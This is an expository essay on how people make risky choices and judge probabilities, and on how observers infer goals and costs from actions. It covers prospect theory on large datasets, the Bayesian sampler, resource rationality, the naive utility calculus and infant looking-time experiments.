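Researchers had tested prospect theory and its rivals on small sets of problems, often ones they had picked because people answer them oddly. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, introduced a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems. They drew the problems at random from a computer-generated set and recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 16 people faced each problem. Each participant answered 20 problems and earned $0.75 plus 10% of the winnings from one of them, picked at random. In 16 of the 20, participants also learned what the rejected option would have paid.

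*SimBench* (2025) reproduces a problem in which machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and otherwise takes $1, while machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and otherwise pays $23. The expected value is $24.65 for A and $21.10 for B, but only A carries a risk of loss.

In the dataset, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between people's choices and the option with the higher expected value. This figure somewhat exaggerates how far people depart from maximizing expected value. That rule predicts that everyone will choose the same option in a given problem, so it can't match the varying shares of people who choose each one.

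Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, compared theories on 9,831 of the problems. To give each theory its best chance, they had a neural network learn its adjustable parts. For expected utility theory, for example, they kept the formula Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) and had the network learn the utility function u that best predicted people's choices. They then tested each model on about 1,000 problems that were not used to train it.

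| Model | What it can adjust | Problems on which it picks the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Utilities | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Utilities and probability weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Which of two utility functions and two weighting functions applies to a problem | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything about either gamble | 84.81% |

Expected utility theory does well here, and prospect theory improves on it by less than one percentage point. The learned probability weights also exaggerated small chances much less than in earlier applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the wider range of problems. Problems designed to reveal a bias can make it look larger than it is in choices generally.

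However, predicting the majority's choice is a lenient test, because a model passes whether 55% or 95% of people chose that option. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) reports that, on the full dataset, prospect theory explains 45.6% of the variance in people's choices and a neural network explains 73.8%. So the classic theories usually identify the more popular option but are much worse at predicting how popular it is.

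The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. Expected utility theory and prospect theory rule this out because they value each gamble separately. The mixture of theories allows it in a limited way. It has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight, and the best and worst outcomes on offer help determine which one applies. The model therefore describes people as switching between strategies. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reached a similar result with a program that searches for formulas. On choices13k, the program rediscovered expected utility theory and prospect theory, but its best formula compared the two gambles directly and concentrated on the advantages of each.

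The experiment is weaker evidence about losses. If the reward picked for payment was negative, the participant got no bonus but didn't have to pay anything. For example, a sure loss of $10 and an even chance of losing $30 or winning $10 both have an expected value of −$10, but the sure loss pays no bonus, while the gamble pays an average of 50 cents. Someone who gambled here might have been trying to avoid a loss, as prospect theory predicts, or just trying to earn a bonus.

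The mixture of theories also needs a fixed probability that people will carelessly choose a gamble whose every outcome is worse than the alternative's, and that choice serves no obvious goal. Less obvious noise can look like a preference. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) shows that people who maximize expected value can appear to avoid or seek risk if their preferences and responses both fluctuate. Similar noise can make people who follow expected utility theory appear to distort probabilities. For example, if Ana misjudges a 5% chance by up to ten points, she can overestimate it by ten points but underestimate it by only five, so on average she overestimates it.

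The same approach works for choices that depend on what someone else will do. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games and found that a neural network predicted them better than the leading theories. But accurate prediction does not explain why people choose as they do, and Peterson and colleagues expect human theorists will still have to work out the mental processes involved.

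### Judging probabilities from a few samples

Chater describes three responses to the evidence that people violate rational standards. The first divides the mind into a fast, error-prone system and a slow, rational one. He finds this unsatisfying because rational models work best for vision and movement, which are fast. The second gives up on rational models, but this leaves it unclear why people can make and follow plans. The third keeps the models and adds limits on computation. He and the psychologist Adam Sanborn have taken this approach to probability.

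They propose that the mind draws a few examples from memory or imagination and counts them, rather than calculating probabilities. If Ana wonders whether the farther café will have a free table, she might recall ten visits and count seven on which she found one. BEAST, the best hand-built theory of choices between gambles before choices13k, also assumes that people run a few mental simulations and combine them with an estimate of expected value.

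Sampling explains some well-known errors. People wrongly think more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel ended in "ing", and how many had N as their sixth letter. People gave a higher number for "ing", although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has N as its sixth letter.

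The method has a weakness when the samples are few. If Ana recalls only one visit and she found a table, simple counting makes the probability 100%. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, argue that people correct for this by combining their samples with a prior expectation about probabilities in general. If S of N samples contain the event, the estimate is

(S + b) / (N + 2b)

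where b is the strength of the prior. The formula is equivalent to adding b imaginary samples in which the event happened and b in which it did not. With b = 1, which treats all probabilities as equally likely beforehand, Ana's single visit gives an estimate of 2/3.

If the event's probability in Ana's mind is P, her samples contain it NP times on average, so her average estimate is (NP + b) / (N + 2b). This pulls every estimate towards 50%, more strongly when N is smaller. People do avoid extreme estimates, which psychologists call conservatism.

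The formula can also produce the *conjunction error*, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Suppose that in Ana's mind 5% of days are icy and 4% are both icy and windy. She draws 10 samples to judge ice, but only 4 to judge ice and wind, because she has to check two things about each remembered day. With b = 1, her average estimates are

ice: (10 × 0.05 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.125

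ice and wind: (4 × 0.04 + 1) / (4 + 2) ≈ 0.19

Often neither set of samples contains a matching day. She then estimates 1/12 for ice and 1/6 for ice and wind, because finding no match in four samples is weaker evidence than finding none in ten. If she drew ten samples for both, her estimates for ice and wind would average about 0.117, and the error would disappear on average.

Setting b = 1 exaggerates the effect. Zhu and colleagues estimated b at 0.27 from how often English texts use phrases such as "fair chance" and "doubtful". At that value the error is smaller but remains, with averages of about 7% for ice and 9% for ice and wind together.

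The estimates in this example also match the probability weights in the earlier one. With 10 samples and b = 1, a 5% chance becomes 12.5% and a 95% chance becomes 87.5%, which is enough to produce the fourfold pattern. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) makes a related proposal, that Bayesian inference produces the distorted weights, and its analysis includes choices between gambles by 153 people. A sampling explanation is harder to defend because participants in these experiments read the exact probabilities on the screen, so it has to assume that they imagine outcomes anyway.

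### Experiments on the Bayesian sampler

The cognitive scientist Fintan Costello and the physicist Paul Watts had already proposed a simpler explanation. In their model, people count samples without any prior but misread each one with probability d, so their average estimate is (1 − 2d)P + d. This equals the Bayesian sampler's average when d = b / (N + 2b). For most judgments, the two models therefore predict the same averages, although one explains them by a sensible correction and the other by faulty memory.

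The two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given that it is icy. In Costello and Watts's model, people misread both the ice and the frost, while in the Bayesian sampler they imagine icy days and check only for frost. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 participants for 40 judgments about English weather, three times each. The questions paired "icy" with "frosty" and "normal" with "typical", because the models disagree most about events that usually happen together.

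They then combined the judgments in four ways that should each total zero under probability theory and average zero under the noise model. The Bayesian sampler instead predicted positive totals for the rare pair and negative totals for the common pair. Seven of the eight totals differed reliably from zero in the predicted direction. When the researchers fitted the models to each person's average answers, the Bayesian sampler fit best for 40 participants, the noise model for 18 and simple counting for one.

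Another experiment, with 84 participants and less closely related pairs such as "cold" and "rainy", gave weaker support for the Bayesian sampler. It fitted the average answers of 52 people best, but the four totals didn't distinguish between the models. The individual answers supported it even less. The Bayesian sampler predicted their spread better if people drew at most 17 samples, but when the researchers allowed 24 or more, the noise model fitted most participants better. Rounding may have affected this comparison, since people tend to answer 70% rather than 68%.

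The results therefore support the Bayesian sampler's treatment of conditional probabilities more than its claim that people make a rational correction. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a noise model that treated conditional probabilities the same way would predict the same averages.

Other theories explain some results better than the basic Bayesian sampler and others worse. One holds that people judge a conjunction by averaging the probabilities of its parts. It predicts that the conjunction error never occurs less often than chance, but for some pairs of events it does. The sampler can't explain why the order of questions affects the answers, but quantum probability models, which borrow their mathematics from physics, can. It also fails when people rank two events one way in conditional judgments and the opposite way in conjunctions.

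Zhu and colleagues suggest that some of these failures come from treating samples as independent. When people list animals, for example, one animal tends to bring a similar one to mind. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) builds this dependence into the model and extends the model to choices, confidence and response times.

### Including the cost of thinking

The Bayesian sampler takes the number of samples as given. *Resource rationality*, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, also asks how much thinking is worthwhile. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the idea as optimality under constraints, in contrast to treating mental limits as departures from rationality. The best way of thinking is the one that maximizes

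expected utility of the resulting action − cost of the computation

Suppose Ana wins €1 if she guesses which of two lights will come on, and the left one comes on 70% of the time. She imagines a few rounds and picks whichever light comes on more often in them. If she imagines one round, she picks the left light 70% of the time, like the animals that divide their visits between two feeding places, and wins 58% of the time. Imagining three rounds raises her chance of winning to 61.4%, five to 63.5% and seven to 65.0%. If she would give up 1 cent to avoid the effort of imagining each round, five rounds are best, leaving her 58.5 cents on average after subtracting the effort. If she would give up 2 cents, she should imagine only one.

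With a prize of €10, the sixth and seventh samples together add about 15 cents to her expected winnings, so they are worth taking even at 2 cents each. This fits experiments in which people choose the more likely option more consistently when the reward is larger.

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same reasoning to *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just considered. Someone asks Ana whether a theatre has more or fewer than 100 seats, and then how many it has. If she thought for long enough, she would say 200. She starts from 100, and each step of thought halves the remaining distance to 200. She loses one point for each seat of error and ten points for each step.

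| Steps | Estimate | Cost of error | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 175 | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 187.5 | 12.5 | 30 | 42.5 |
| 4 | 193.75 | 6.25 | 40 | 46.25 |

She should stop after three steps, at about 188. If the first question had mentioned 300 seats, she should have stopped at about 213. Her answer depends on an irrelevant number, but correcting it further would not be worth the time. The analysis predicts more anchoring when people are in a hurry and less when errors have more serious consequences.

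Ana can't see this table. To know that a fourth step isn't worthwhile, she would need to know how far off she still was, and working that out also takes thought. The model is more plausible if she has learned from similar questions roughly when to stop. The model also predicts only a pull towards the starting number, whereas a 2022 paper by Spicer and colleagues reports both anchoring and repulsion.

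### Whether a suitable cost can excuse any error

Critics object that an analyst can make almost any mistake look rational by choosing the right penalty for thinking. If Ana had stopped at 150, the analyst could say that each step carried a penalty of 40 points. Her total loss would then be 100 for no steps, 90 for one and 105 for two, so stopping after one step would be best. If she had stayed at 100, the analyst could justify that too by setting the penalty at 60. Critics made the same complaint about priors and goals in rational analysis, and resource rationality gives the analyst another quantity to adjust.

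A cost fitted to one result also has to predict others. Stopping after three steps is best for Ana only if each step costs between 6.25 and 12.5 points. If the experimenter doubles the penalty for errors, every cost in that range makes four steps best, so the model predicts an answer of about 194. If she instead gave the same answer as before or became more anchored, that would count against the model. Some errors would not be rational at any cost per step. If Ana thinks for a while and says 80, she has spent effort reaching a worse answer than the one she started with.

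This reply fails if the analyst can change how much time or effort thinking is assumed to take after seeing the result, for example by saying that the higher penalty made Ana nervous and slowed her thinking. Researchers therefore need evidence about that time or effort that is independent of the error they want to explain. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) observes that economic models of limited attention and information usually take the limitation as given and derive behaviour from it. It contrasts them with work on what a computational procedure can carry out at all.

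Such work can justify including the effort of thinking in a model without evidence from people's mistakes. A shopper deciding whether to buy each of 20 items has 1,048,576 possible baskets to compare. If the value of each item doesn't depend on the others, 20 separate decisions are enough to find the best basket. In 2022, the economist Camara used similar reasoning to explain why people often consider choices one at a time, even when the choices affect each other. The argument shows that people need some shortcut, but not that they use the best one.

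The Bayesian sampler shows how hard it can be to identify which limit on time, memory or effort explains a behavior. Using the same prior for every question makes a person's estimates inconsistent on average. Zhu and colleagues point out that a different prior would make them consistent and that its formula is about as easy to use, so the effort of calculation doesn't explain why people would use the inconsistent one. They suggest that real questions are often ambiguous about whether they concern one event or two, which would make a single rule more robust. This may be right, but they proposed it to explain a mismatch they had already found, so it needs a separate test. One such test could check whether the conjunction error shrinks when the question makes clear which events it combines.

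Even a well-supported resource-rational model doesn't fully determine what a person wants. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that work on AI safety has taken up resource rationality because AI systems are supposed to serve the preferences of people, who have limited cognitive abilities. But in the theatre example, Ana's best stopping point depends only on the ratio of the penalty for errors to the penalty for each step, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Someone who sees her stop early can't tell from her answer whether she cares little about being right or finds the question tiring.

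## The naive utility calculus: how observers reason from actions to goals

Observers in everyday life have the same problem, but they usually settle on an answer. Ana's colleague saw only that she walked to the farther café, and he concluded that she liked it better. The naive utility calculus is an account of how he reached that conclusion. He has a rough theory of how people choose, which he can use as a *forward model* to predict what Ana would do if she had particular wants. He then uses it as an *inverse model*, working backwards from what she did to the wants that would best predict it.

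### The model in three steps

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues start with plans. A plan is a series of actions that leads to some end state, such as having an orange. Its utility is the reward of the end state minus the cost of every action on the way:

U(plan) = R(end state) − Σ C(actionᵢ)

The reward R measures how much Ana wants the end state, and the cost C measures what an action takes from her in effort, time or anything else she would rather keep. Rewards from other things she picks up along the way count too. Someone who always chose perfectly would follow the plan with the highest utility, or stay put if every plan's utility were negative.

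The next step allows for imperfect choice. Better plans are more probable, but none is certain:

P(plan) = exp(U(plan) / k) / Σ exp(U(each available plan) / k)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and k is the amount of noise. This rule is called *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann or softmax choice. The relative probability of two plans depends only on the difference in their utilities. If one plan is better than another by 2, it is about 7.4 times as likely when k = 1, but only 1.6 times as likely when k = 4. The best plan becomes certain as k approaches zero, and all plans become equally likely as k grows.

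Finally, the observer applies Bayes' rule to infer costs and rewards from actions:

P(C, R | actions) = P(actions | C, R) × P(C, R) / P(actions)

Several plans can begin with the same actions. If Ana walks to the office kitchen, she may want any of the things in it, so her colleague has to add up the probabilities of all the plans that start that way.

### An apple and an orange

In the kitchen there is an apple on the counter, which costs Ana 1 to reach, and an orange on a high shelf, which costs her 3. She is going to take one of them. Her colleague considers three hypotheses about her tastes and thinks them equally likely. With k = 1, they lead to these predictions:

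| Hypothesis | Reward of orange, apple | Utility of orange, apple | Chance that she takes the orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers orange | 6, 2 | 3, 1 | 0.88 |
| Indifferent | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 0.12 |
| Prefers apple | 2, 6 | −1, 5 | 0.002 |

The hypotheses started out equally likely, so if Ana takes the orange, the colleague can apply Bayes' rule by dividing each chance in the last column by the column's sum. That sum is very close to 1, so the probability that Ana prefers oranges is also about 0.88. The next table gives the colleague's beliefs after each choice.

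| Hypothesis | Before | Takes orange, k = 1 | Takes apple, k = 1 | Takes orange, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers orange | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Indifferent | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Prefers apple | 0.33 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

He learns much less if she takes the apple than if she takes the orange. Taking the apple nearly rules out a preference for oranges, but he still can't tell whether she likes apples better or just didn't feel like climbing. An observer who treated every choice as a preference would overlook the second possibility.

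In the last column, he thinks Ana chooses carelessly (k = 4), so seeing her take one orange makes him only slightly more than 50% sure that she prefers oranges. If her choices on different days are independent, he has to see her take the orange on four days to be as sure as he was after one day at k = 1.

Observers can also learn from hesitation. According to Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, people waver more between plans whose utilities are similar. If Ana reaches for the orange, turns back to the apple and then looks up at the shelf again, the two plans probably have about the same utility for her. Since the cost of reaching the orange is 2 higher, she must value it about 2 more than the apple.

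### Why effort and refusal are informative

Suppose the orange had also been on the counter, at a cost of 1. If Ana took it, the probability that she prefers oranges would rise only to 0.65, and the probability that she is indifferent would stay at a third. Reaching up for the orange is better evidence that she prefers oranges, because someone who didn't much care would have taken the fruit that was easier to reach.

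The same reasoning works when there is only one thing to choose. Suppose the reward Ana gets from a single mango could be anything from 0 to 10, and ignore noise. If fetching it costs 1 and she fetches it, the reward is between 1 and 10, so her colleague learns very little. If fetching it costs 8 and she fetches it, the reward is between 8 and 10.

For refusals, the order reverses, and an observer learns more when the cost is low. If she won't fetch the mango at a cost of 8, its reward could be anything from 0 to 8, but if she won't fetch it at a cost of 1, she hardly wants it. This is why a friend who won't pass the salt seems ruder than one who won't help you move house.

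However, an offer at a moderate cost can reveal more on average about what someone wants than one at a high cost. If all values from 0 to 10 are equally likely, Ana's colleague learns most on average from a cost of 5, because either answer halves the range. At a cost of 8, Ana will turn down the mango four times out of five, and then he learns little.

An observer who already knows the rewards can use the same reasoning to infer costs. If Ana climbs for a fruit she barely likes, climbing must be easy for her, and if she leaves a fruit she loves on the shelf, it must be hard. If she climbs for a fruit she loves, the observer learns little about how hard climbing is for her.

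Costs can include searching as well as physical effort. If Ana takes three red sweets in a row from a bag of mostly green ones, she must have been looking for them, so red ones are probably worth the search to her. If the bag is mostly red, they could just be the nearest ones. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also apply the idea to teaching. If someone demonstrates only one button on a two-button machine, a learner may reasonably blame them for leaving out the other, since showing it would have taken almost no effort. Leaving some out is understandable when the machine has fifty buttons.

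### How the model differs from its relatives

In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (2003) proposed a simpler theory, the naive theory of rational action, to explain how one-year-olds interpret what people do. In their view, infants relate an action to a goal state and to the constraints of the situation, without attributing any beliefs or desires. They do this using a principle of rational action. As *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) states it, a goal explains an action only if the action seems to be the most justifiable way to reach that goal within the constraints of reality. The goal of getting the orange explains why Ana fetches a stool if the orange is out of reach, but not if it is next to her hand.

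This principle predicts that people will take an efficient route to a given goal. It doesn't distinguish an Ana who would climb three flights of stairs for an orange from one who would barely stand on a stool, since both fetch the stool in the same way. The naive utility calculus also assumes that people reach their goals efficiently, but it adds an account of how they choose those goals, and so predicts when they will give up.

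Efficiency is one of several possible bases for attributing goals. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely point out that reasoning from an action to a goal, or from a goal to an action, always needs some further assumption. They compare efficiency reasoning with two alternatives. An observer might have learned that fetching the stool usually ends with someone holding an orange, or might imagine fetching it himself and notice what his goal would be. Learned associations help little with an action nobody has seen before, and imagining oneself in Ana's place works badly if she is much shorter than the observer or hates oranges.

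*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) turned the efficiency principle into a calculation. It describes the agent's situation as a *Markov decision problem*, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and each action's outcomes and costs or rewards. In golf, for example, the state includes the ball's position and the score, and each shot has a cost of 1. *Inverse planning* applies Bayes' rule to a model of how an agent would plan in such a problem, assuming the agent is noisily rational at each step.

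The agents move around a grid, where a straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step √2, until they reach the goal. Because longer routes cost more, an observer can learn from the routes an agent did not take. Suppose two exits lie beyond a wall, and the shortest way to one is through a gap in the wall. An agent who walks around the wall is probably not heading for that exit. If the wall has no gap, the same walk is compatible with both exits.

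In this model the layout determines the costs, so a step has the same cost for every agent. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, object that the same wall can be trivial for one person and exhausting for another. If costs depend partly on the person, an observer can learn about Ana's abilities as well as her wants, and can excuse her for not doing something she finds hard.

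The 2009 model also assumes that agents can see everything, so their beliefs are always true. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues removed this assumption in 2017 with a model that infers beliefs and desires together. Say Ana walks to the high shelf, looks up, finds it empty and comes back for the apple. A model without beliefs would have to treat the detour as noise or a change of mind. If the observer considers what she might have believed, the detour is good evidence that she expected an orange and preferred it to the apple.

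Inverse decision-making deals with choices between options that have several features, and leaves out routes and costs. Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested such a model on children's inferences, and Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) used an essentially identical one with adults in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*. The utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its features, and the person chooses by the softmax rule. If Alice orders the only lunch box with an aubergine sandwich, she probably likes aubergine. But if it is also the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie.

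Social psychologists had earlier tried to write down rules for such cases directly. One rule was that the fewer distinctive features the chosen option has, the more confident an observer can be that the person wanted a particular one of them. Another was that confidence should rise with the number of features the person gave up. These rules can conflict. Suppose Rachel takes a bag containing only liquorice, turning down two bags with one other sweet each. Lee takes a bag with liquorice and a caramel, turning down two bags with two other sweets each. Under the first rule, an observer should be more confident that Rachel wanted the liquorice, because her bag contained nothing else, but under the second, the observer should be more confident that Lee did, because Lee gave up more sweets.

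Inverting a model of choice answers this question without a special rule. If every sweet is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, and k = 1, the probability that liquorice is worth 2 rises from 50% to about 66% for Rachel and 65% for Lee. Jern and colleagues' full model also slightly favours Rachel. A difference of one percentage point would be hard to detect in anyone's judgment, so the advantage here is mostly that the answer follows from assumptions made for other reasons.

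The softmax rule can also mislead an observer. Jern and colleagues discuss a well-known example in which a commuter can drive or take a red bus, and the company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The rule treats each bus as a separate option. Suppose the observer thinks the car is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less than a bus, with k = 1. When the commuter drives, the observer's confidence that the car is worth more rises to 73% if there is one bus and to 79% if there are two. Adding a bus that differs only in color shouldn't change the inference, and Jern and colleagues note that other choice rules avoid this problem.

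### One action, many explanations

Ana's reach for the orange would make just as much sense if its reward were 13 and the shelf cost her 10, instead of 6 and 3, because the utility is 3 either way. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledged in their 2014 paper that an action shows that the reward is high relative to the cost, but doesn't determine either number. An observer therefore can't tell from the reach alone whether Ana is making a great effort for a fruit she adores or a small effort for a fruit she quite likes, though the two are very different.

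This is a problem of *identifiability*, which is whether the available data could in principle single out one answer. The two explanations give the same probability to every choice Ana could make in this kitchen, so by Bayes' rule, their relative probability would stay the same even if she took the orange every day for a year.

Changing the situation can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose someone moves the orange, doubling the cost of reaching it. Its utility falls to 0 if the original cost was 3, and to −7 if it was 10. The apple's utility is still 1, so with k = 1 Ana should take the orange 27% of the time under the first explanation and about 0.03% of the time under the second. If she takes it, the original climb was almost certainly easy for her, but if she takes the apple, her colleague learns much less. He also has to assume that her taste for oranges hasn't changed and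 that he knows how the cost grows with height.

A single long action sometimes contains this kind of variation. In one of Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' test scenes, an agent crosses a map with two types of terrain and can pick up either of two packages on the way. A detour around one terrain suggests it is hard to cross, and a package left behind probably wasn't worth the extra distance. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues report that in such scenes, a model that infers both costs and rewards matched people's judgments better than models that infer only goals.

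Some ambiguity remains even then, because multiplying all the rewards and costs and k by ten leaves every choice probability unchanged. A reward of 6 therefore has no meaning by itself. This matters little for predicting what Ana will do next, but it matters a lot when deciding which of two people wants a single orange more and should get it.

It can also be unclear what counts as a cost, since Ana may enjoy climbing and have no interest in the orange. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and consider other possibilities only when the default can't explain what they see. A theorist could explain away any awkward judgment by saying that people had abandoned the default, but the proposal becomes testable if it specifies when they will do so. For example, people should say that Ana likes climbing if she goes up, takes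 nothing and comes down again, but not if she comes down with an orange.

The ambiguity is only a weak objection to the psychological theory. People are often unsure whether someone is keen or just energetic, and a good model of their reasoning should reproduce that uncertainty. The ambiguity is a stronger objection to any claim that people judge Ana correctly, because her behaviour fits more than one explanation and they rely on their prior expectations to choose between them.

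### Whether noise protects the theory from failure

Noisy rationality gives every action some probability. If Ana does something that seems pointless, the theorist can always call it noise, and a large enough k makes almost anything unsurprising. This looks like critics' complaint about priors and thinking costs in rational analysis and resource rationality.

But noise that makes Ana's odd choices more likely also makes her sensible ones less likely, because the probabilities of all her options must add up to 1. Suppose she is known to prefer oranges, as in the first row of the table, and over ten days she takes the orange nine times and the apple once. With k = 1, that sequence has a probability of about 0.038. With k = 4, the single apple is much less surprising, but the whole sequence has a probability of only 0.005. Baker and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a very noisy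 model fits most paths moderately well but none closely.

Participants watched agents move through mazes and judged where the agents were going. A model in which each agent had one fixed goal could explain detours only as noise. Even at its best noise level, its predictions correlated with participants' judgments at 0.82, compared with 0.97 for a model in which goals could change. When participants judged afterwards what an agent's goal had been at an earlier point, the correlations were 0.57 for the fixed-goal model and 0.95 for the changing-goal model.

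However, the best noise level (k, in the terms used here) for the model with changing goals rose from 0.5 in the first task to 2 in the second. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second task was harder, or that participants expected more erratic behaviour because the instructions said that nobody was sure how the agents decided where to go. Both explanations are reasonable, but they came after the result. Jern and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing k at 1 and choosing their prior in advance.

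Some of the theory's predictions hold at any noise level. For example, taking the orange is stronger evidence of a preference for oranges when the orange is harder to reach. At k = 4, taking it raises the probability of that preference to 0.49 if both fruits are on the counter, and to 0.53 if the orange is on the shelf. If people reliably judged the easy choice to be the stronger evidence, the theory could not explain their judgments at any value of k.

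It is also unclear what the noise represents. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues attribute it to people's inexact estimates of their own utilities, and Baker and colleagues to variability in how they carry out their plans. Jern and colleagues attribute it to influences the observer can't see, such as a wish for variety. In that case Ana may be choosing perfectly, and k measures what her colleague doesn't know about her. This would explain why k should differ between situations. As Jern and colleagues remark, hardly anyone would expect a person to choose at random between $10 and $20, because there is little room for hidden reasons.

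Treating mistakes as random noise works poorly when someone makes the same mistake every time. Suppose Ana loves oranges but never looks at the high shelf, where the oranges are, and takes the apple ten days in a row. A colleague who allows for a lot of noise (k = 4) will still become 94% sure that she prefers apples.

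## Experiments on whether people expect others to act rationally

The calculations about Ana and her orange show what an observer would conclude if he reasoned according to the naive utility calculus. To test whether people reason this way, researchers have shown short scenes to adults, children and babies as young as three months, and recorded their responses.

Some of the results support only the claim that people expect others to act efficiently, not the naive utility calculus's further claim that people expect others to weigh rewards against costs. For example, a baby who is surprised by a pointless detour may have no idea how agents choose their goals.

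### Efficient routes and looking time

Infants can't say what they expect, so researchers time how long they look at different events. An infant watches one event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, and then sees two test events. Infants tend to look longer at what is new or unexpected, so a difference in looking time between the two test events is a clue to what they expected.

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) used this method with one-year-olds. On a screen, a small circle repeatedly approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Then the rectangle disappeared. In one test event the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

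The infants looked longer at the jump. If they were simply interested in new movements, they would have looked longer at the straight path, because they had already seen the jump many times and had never seen the straight path. The result makes sense if they expected the circle to take the shortest path to its goal. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, report the same result at nine months. In another study they describe, infants had similar expectations even when the shapes showed none of the usual signs of being alive, such as starting to move by themselves.

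Looking time is an ambiguous measure. If infants look longer at one event than another, they can tell the two apart, but the reason for the longer look is unclear. Infants sometimes look longer at something familiar, and a jump may hold their attention better than a straight slide regardless of what they expect. Researchers therefore need control conditions, and their evidence is stronger if they predict in advance which event infants will watch longer.

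Liu's *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants* describes three experiments with such controls that she and Elizabeth Spelke ran, each with 20 six-month-olds. In one, the infants watched a character leap over tall barriers, which were then replaced by a low one. They looked longer when the character still leapt high than when it jumped just high enough. Both jumps cleared the barrier, so the infants must have expected more than just that characters get past obstacles. In another experiment, the barrier was never in the character's path, and the infants showed no consistent preference, which suggests that high jumps are not simply more fun to watch. In the last, the barrier was out of the way at first and then blocked the path. The infants again looked longer at the high jump, although they had never seen this character clear an obstacle before.

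Liu and her colleagues also tested 152 three-month-olds, who could not yet reach for objects themselves, in five experiments. The babies watched a person reach over a barrier for an object, and then saw the person reach for it with the barrier gone. They looked longer at a reach that still curved than at a straight one, but only if the object lit up when the hand touched it. If the hand stopped short and the object lit up half a second later, they looked equally long at both reaches. They seem to have needed to see the reach achieve something before they expected it to be efficient.

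Infants could form the right expectation in all of these experiments without thinking about anyone's mind. The title of the 1995 paper refers to Dennett's intentional stance, but three years later Csibra and Gergely favoured their own account, in which infants don't attribute beliefs or desires. Adults tend to say that the circle wants to reach the other one and thinks the rectangle is solid. Csibra and Gergely admit that they cannot prove that infants don't also attribute such desires and beliefs to the circle.

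The results also don't require infants to reason about utility. The goal was fixed in every scene, and only the agent's way of reaching it was open. The results support attributed rationality in the narrow sense that infants expect an agent to choose efficient means.

In one well-known study, an adult switched on a light by touching it with her head, and 14-month-olds copied this odd action more often if her hands had been free than if they had been occupied. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that infants inferred a special reason for using the head when a hand would have been easier. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, perceptual distraction, in which one situation distracted the infants from the action more than the other did. Both explanations fit the finding, so it is poor evidence that infants reason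 about other people's reasons.

### Inferring what an agent values from its effort

Expecting an agent to act efficiently isn't enough to predict which of two goals it will prefer. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants can infer this preference from how hard the agent tried to reach each goal.

In the first of three experiments, an animated character had two companions, one yellow and one blue. It jumped a low barrier to reach the yellow one but turned back from a medium barrier. For the blue one, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one. It therefore jumped once and turned back once for each companion, and all its jumps took the same amount of time. Then the barriers disappeared, and the character, standing between the two companions, approached one of them.

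Suppose the three barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump. If the character maximizes utility, reaching the yellow companion is worth between 1 and 2 units to it, and reaching the blue one between 2 and 3, so it should choose blue when both are equally easy to reach. The single-goal barrier experiments give no reason to expect this choice, because every jump here was an efficient way to get to the other side.

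The researchers repeated the experiment with ramps of different steepness and with gaps of different widths. On average, infants looked longer each time the character chose the companion for whom it had made less effort:

| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time, lower-value choice | Looking time, higher-value choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
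| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

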